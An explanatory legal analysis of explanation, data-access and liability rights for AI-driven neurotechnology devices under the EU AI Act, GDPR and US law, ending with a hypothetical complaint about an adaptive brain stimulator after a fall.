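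For the devices it covers, the European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires enough transparency for "deployers" to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must give the system's accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also describe the training data and the system's performance for particular groups, which is much of what Schopp and colleagues' interviewees wanted. Information that helps explain an output is required only "where applicable", so a manufacturer doesn't have to add SHAP scores to a network that lacks them.

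A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. The deployer would normally be the hospital. A patient uses her implant privately, so Article 13 gives her no direct rights. But someone who used a speech BCI in a paid job might count as the deployer of her own decoder.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for overreliance. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for an implant that nobody monitors at night. For a stimulator, a safe state would often be fixed stimulation rather than none. Article 14 doesn't require a manufacturer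 to show that clinicians catch the system's errors, and the reading experiments mostly didn't measure whether they do.

As of December 2026, neither article applies to medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had been published, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its publisher has since updated.

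Many devices will remain exempt after the duties begin in August 2028. If a manufacturer has sold one unit of a model before then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it changes the design significantly. A stimulator launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but it is arguable whether that includes devices for public hospitals.

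The duties may also become narrower. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it can limit Articles 13 and 14 in those cases. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would stop most of the Act from applying directly to medical devices, as the Omnibus has already done for machinery.

### Does Article 86 cover medical devices?

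Of the AI Act's provisions, Article 86 comes closest to a personal right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision affects a person legally, or in a similarly significant way, that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

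The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives a right to an explanation only for systems "listed in Annex III". Medical devices come under Annex I, so Article 86 does not cover a stimulator or EEG reader that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

Schopp and colleagues write that the Act requires meaningful explanations when high-risk AI is involved in decisions affecting individuals. This is broadly right for Annex III systems but wrong for most of the devices in their study. In *The marriage of neurotechnologies and AI*, Chiurco, Favaro and colleagues (2026) make the looser claim that EU legislation incorporates the principle of "explicability", which is easier to defend because Articles 13 and 14 require that professionals can interpret an output.

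There are exceptions, because a medical device can also have an Annex III use. The Omnibus confirms that the two routes can overlap by specifying which assessment procedure such a system must follow. Possible overlaps include:

- **Emergency triage.** Annex III lists systems that set priorities among emergency patients, and RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that such systems may also be medical devices. A seizure detector sold for this purpose could qualify.
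- **Access to public healthcare.** A health authority might use a model of surgical risk to decide who is eligible for deep brain stimulation. In its draft guidance on this category, the European Commission includes systems that assess eligibility for screening but excludes those that only identify people who need preventive care.
- **Emotion recognition.** Taylor Wessing's *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?* gives the example of a mental health application that reads facial expressions. A decoder that inferred emotions from EEG might be another.

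Annex III also includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. If an insurer's AI used an epilepsy diagnosis to set a premium, the customer could ask the insurer to explain the premium, but she couldn't use Article 86 to make the hospital explain the EEG software behind the diagnosis.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus didn't postpone it, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. However, the rules that make an Annex III system high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Another provision exempts operators of systems on the market before then, unless the design later changes significantly. The right will therefore probably have little practical effect until December 2027.

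Article 86 grants only a right to an explanation and doesn't provide for a review of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right. AlgoSoc, in an opinion piece, takes this to refer mainly to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

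### Data protection law and automated decisions

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers medical devices that process personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such a decision is permitted on the basis of a contract or explicit consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on health data, which normally require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

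The EU Court of Justice explained what that information must include in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If the company believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

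The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one. For a threshold device, a company could easily say, "If the power had stayed below 270, stimulation would not have risen." For a deep network, it could calculate a counterfactual and check it by running the model again. That would satisfy the court's suggestion, but as the earlier examples of noise channels and creatinine show, such an answer may reveal little about the patient's body. A heatmap would be riskier, because the company would have to show that it reflected the model's calculation.

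These rights apply only to solely automated decisions. In *SCHUFA*, a 2023 case about credit scores, the court interpreted "decision" broadly. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract.

The same reasoning could apply to EEG software. A neurologist who reads the recording and reaches her own diagnosis is making the decision herself, but if a clinic without a neurologist accepts the software's label every time, the label is arguably the decision, whoever signs the report. The Norwegian survey's scenario, in which a nurse technician used AI to decide that a patient didn't need a specialist, would raise the same issue if the technician always followed the AI.

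It is harder to say whether Article 22 covers a change in stimulation. Arguably it does, because no person approves the change, and the clinician who set the thresholds is much like a bank manager who wrote a lending rule. But Article 22 seems to be aimed at organisations that judge people, for example by refusing credit or rejecting a job application, whereas a stimulator adjusts a treatment that a doctor prescribed and the patient accepted. A single step of a tenth of a milliamp would also rarely be significant enough, though a series of changes that caused a fall might be. The Court of Justice has not ruled on an implant, and a patient would be unwise to rely on Article 22 alone. Even if she won, human review could change future settings but couldn't undo the stimulation already delivered.

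A decoded word is even less likely to count as a decision about the user, because the decoder is meant to express her own decision. This could change if somebody else acts on the output. Suppose a hospital used a decoder to test whether an unresponsive patient was conscious, and routinely followed the result when deciding whether to continue treatment. The effect on the patient could be extremely serious, and *SCHUFA* would then be a useful precedent.

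Article 15 also gives people a copy of their personal data, whether or not there was an automated decision. The copy is often more useful than an explanation. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice held that patients are entitled to a free first copy of their medical records without giving a reason, even if they want to use it against the person who treated them. The Commission has since proposed letting organisations refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. The proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

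### The American exemption for software a clinician can check

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to health professionals and let them independently review the basis for each one, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption seems to reward explainability, since a developer who makes the reasoning visible can avoid FDA review.

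EEG decoders can't qualify for the exemption, however clearly they explain their outputs, because it excludes software intended to analyse "a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system", and an EEG recorder is such a system. ProtoPMed-EEG shows prototypes and could print the whole sum it computes, but it would still be a device if someone sold it for clinical use. The FDA revised its guidance on decision support in January 2026, but guidance can't change the statute.

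Software that reads a neurologist's written report is different because its input is text. EpiScreen, which highlights the sentences behind its predictions, could in principle qualify for exemption. A developer couldn't exempt a whole EEG system by adding a language model that receives only measurements, as ERIA's does, because the tools that produce those measurements still analyse the signal. Seizure alarms for patients and closed-loop stimulators fail for the additional reason that neither simply gives recommendations to a professional.

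The exclusion looks sensible, since a clinician who can't read EEG couldn't independently review a seizure label. But it also means a developer gains no legal advantage from making an EEG decoder easier to understand. The FDA assesses whether a device is safe and effective for its purpose, and no general federal rule gives patients a right to an explanation of a particular output.

### Guidance on transparency, and UNESCO's recommendation

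In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles on the transparency of machine-learning devices. The regulators advise manufacturers to consider what each audience needs, including patients, and to communicate a device's intended use, performance, limitations, known biases and, "when available", its logic. They also recommend putting information where people will need it, such as on the screen during use, and telling users when an update changes performance. The principles are sound advice for the products described earlier, but they are not legally binding. Because they include a device's logic only when it is available, a manufacturer can also follow them and still sell a network whose logic it can't explain.

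UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It covers medical and consumer devices and recommends that governments protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, treat neural data as sensitive, and make developers transparent and accountable. Patients can't sue under it, and its effect will depend on whether governments write its principles into national law. Because it calls for transparency only in general terms, governments will also have to decide what developers must provide, such as a heatmap, a log or a leaflet.

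In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024. Those laws largely exempt medical records that federal privacy rules already cover, so they are more relevant to a consumer headband than to a hospital's stimulator.

### A complaint about an adaptive stimulator

A hypothetical woman in Germany has Parkinson's disease and an adaptive stimulator that follows thresholds. On 3 March 2026, after several days of violent involuntary movements, she falls and breaks her wrist badly enough to need surgery. She believes the device gave her too much stimulation.

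She should go to her clinic first, and quickly, because around 2 May a 60-day log will lose the record of the fall. A formal GDPR request is too slow to prevent this, because the hospital has a month to reply and can extend that by two more. The request also covers only data that someone holds, and perhaps nobody has downloaded the log. She needs a clinician to export the data, save the current settings and, if necessary, return her to fixed stimulation.

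If a patient asks, German law also requires her doctor to tell her about any circumstances he can recognise that suggest a treatment error. He doesn't have to investigate the manufacturer's software to answer.

She can then request her medical record, including the thresholds, the stimulation limits, the notes from each programming visit and the exported log. The manufacturer may hold more data, and under the GDPR she can request her personal data from the company if it decides why and how that data is processed. The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also gives users of connected products, including medical devices, access to data that the manufacturer can readily obtain from the products. A patient with an implant probably counts as the user. She cannot use either law to get a signal that the implant never stored, and the Data Act does not cover conclusions that a company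 derives from the data with its own complex algorithms.

Suppose the log shows high signal power and maximum stimulation in the hour before the fall. That fits her suspicion, but it doesn't show that the stimulation caused the fall, or whose mistake it was. The maximum may have been too high for her, the device may have responded to movement artefacts, or it may have failed to follow its programmed rule. An independent neurologist could check for the last of these by comparing the log with the settings, as far as the ten-minute averages allow.

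| Who | What they may have to answer for | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Unsuitable thresholds or limits, poor advice, or a slow response to her symptoms | Programming notes, consent form, record of complaints |
| Hospital | Its staff's mistakes, poor training or missing records | Full medical record, staff procedures |
| Manufacturer | A defective device or inadequate warnings | Device data, instructions, reports of similar incidents |

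A claim against the clinician or hospital would normally require her to prove a mistake and the harm it caused. German law helps her if the record doesn't mention a medically important step, because a court then presumes that nobody took it. Her public health insurer can also arrange a free expert opinion on a suspected treatment error. If the clinician chose a reasonable maximum, warned her and adjusted the settings when she complained, the claim may fail even if the stimulation contributed to the fall.

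She can also report the fall to the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices, the German regulator. Once the manufacturer knows of a serious incident that its device may have caused, it must report the incident to the regulator, usually within 15 days, and investigate it. A broken wrist that needs surgery would probably count as serious, but a bad afternoon would not. The regulator can demand a correction or warning for everyone with the device, but it doesn't award compensation. If it has reason to believe that the device caused harm, EU device law requires it to help her obtain the manufacturer's documents if she asks. This duty is subject to confidentiality and data protection, and it doesn't apply if court procedures already deal with disclosure.

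A claim against the manufacturer depends partly on when the device reached the market. Hers falls under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, which requires her to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The court eased this burden for some implants in a 2015 case about Boston Scientific pacemakers and defibrillators. It held that if a group of devices has a potential defect, a court can treat each device as defective without proof that it is faulty. That ruling wouldn't help her if only her settings were wrong.

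A new directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a patient presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it unless the manufacturer rebuts it. She doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to get this help. If her stimulator has an opaque decoder, this could be more useful to her than a right to an explanation, because she could win compensation even if nobody established why the decoder raised the stimulation.

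An American patient would have fewer legal options. Federal privacy rules entitle her to her hospital records, usually within 30 days, but often don't apply to the manufacturer. FDA guidance from 2017 encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to share a patient's own device data on request. She can report the fall to the FDA and sue the clinician or hospital for negligence. However, in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over the safety of devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review, which adaptive stimulators go through. She could still sue the manufacturer if it had broken a federal requirement and state law provided a matching claim. If the device worked exactly as the FDA had approved it, her case against the manufacturer would probably fail, even with a complete log.
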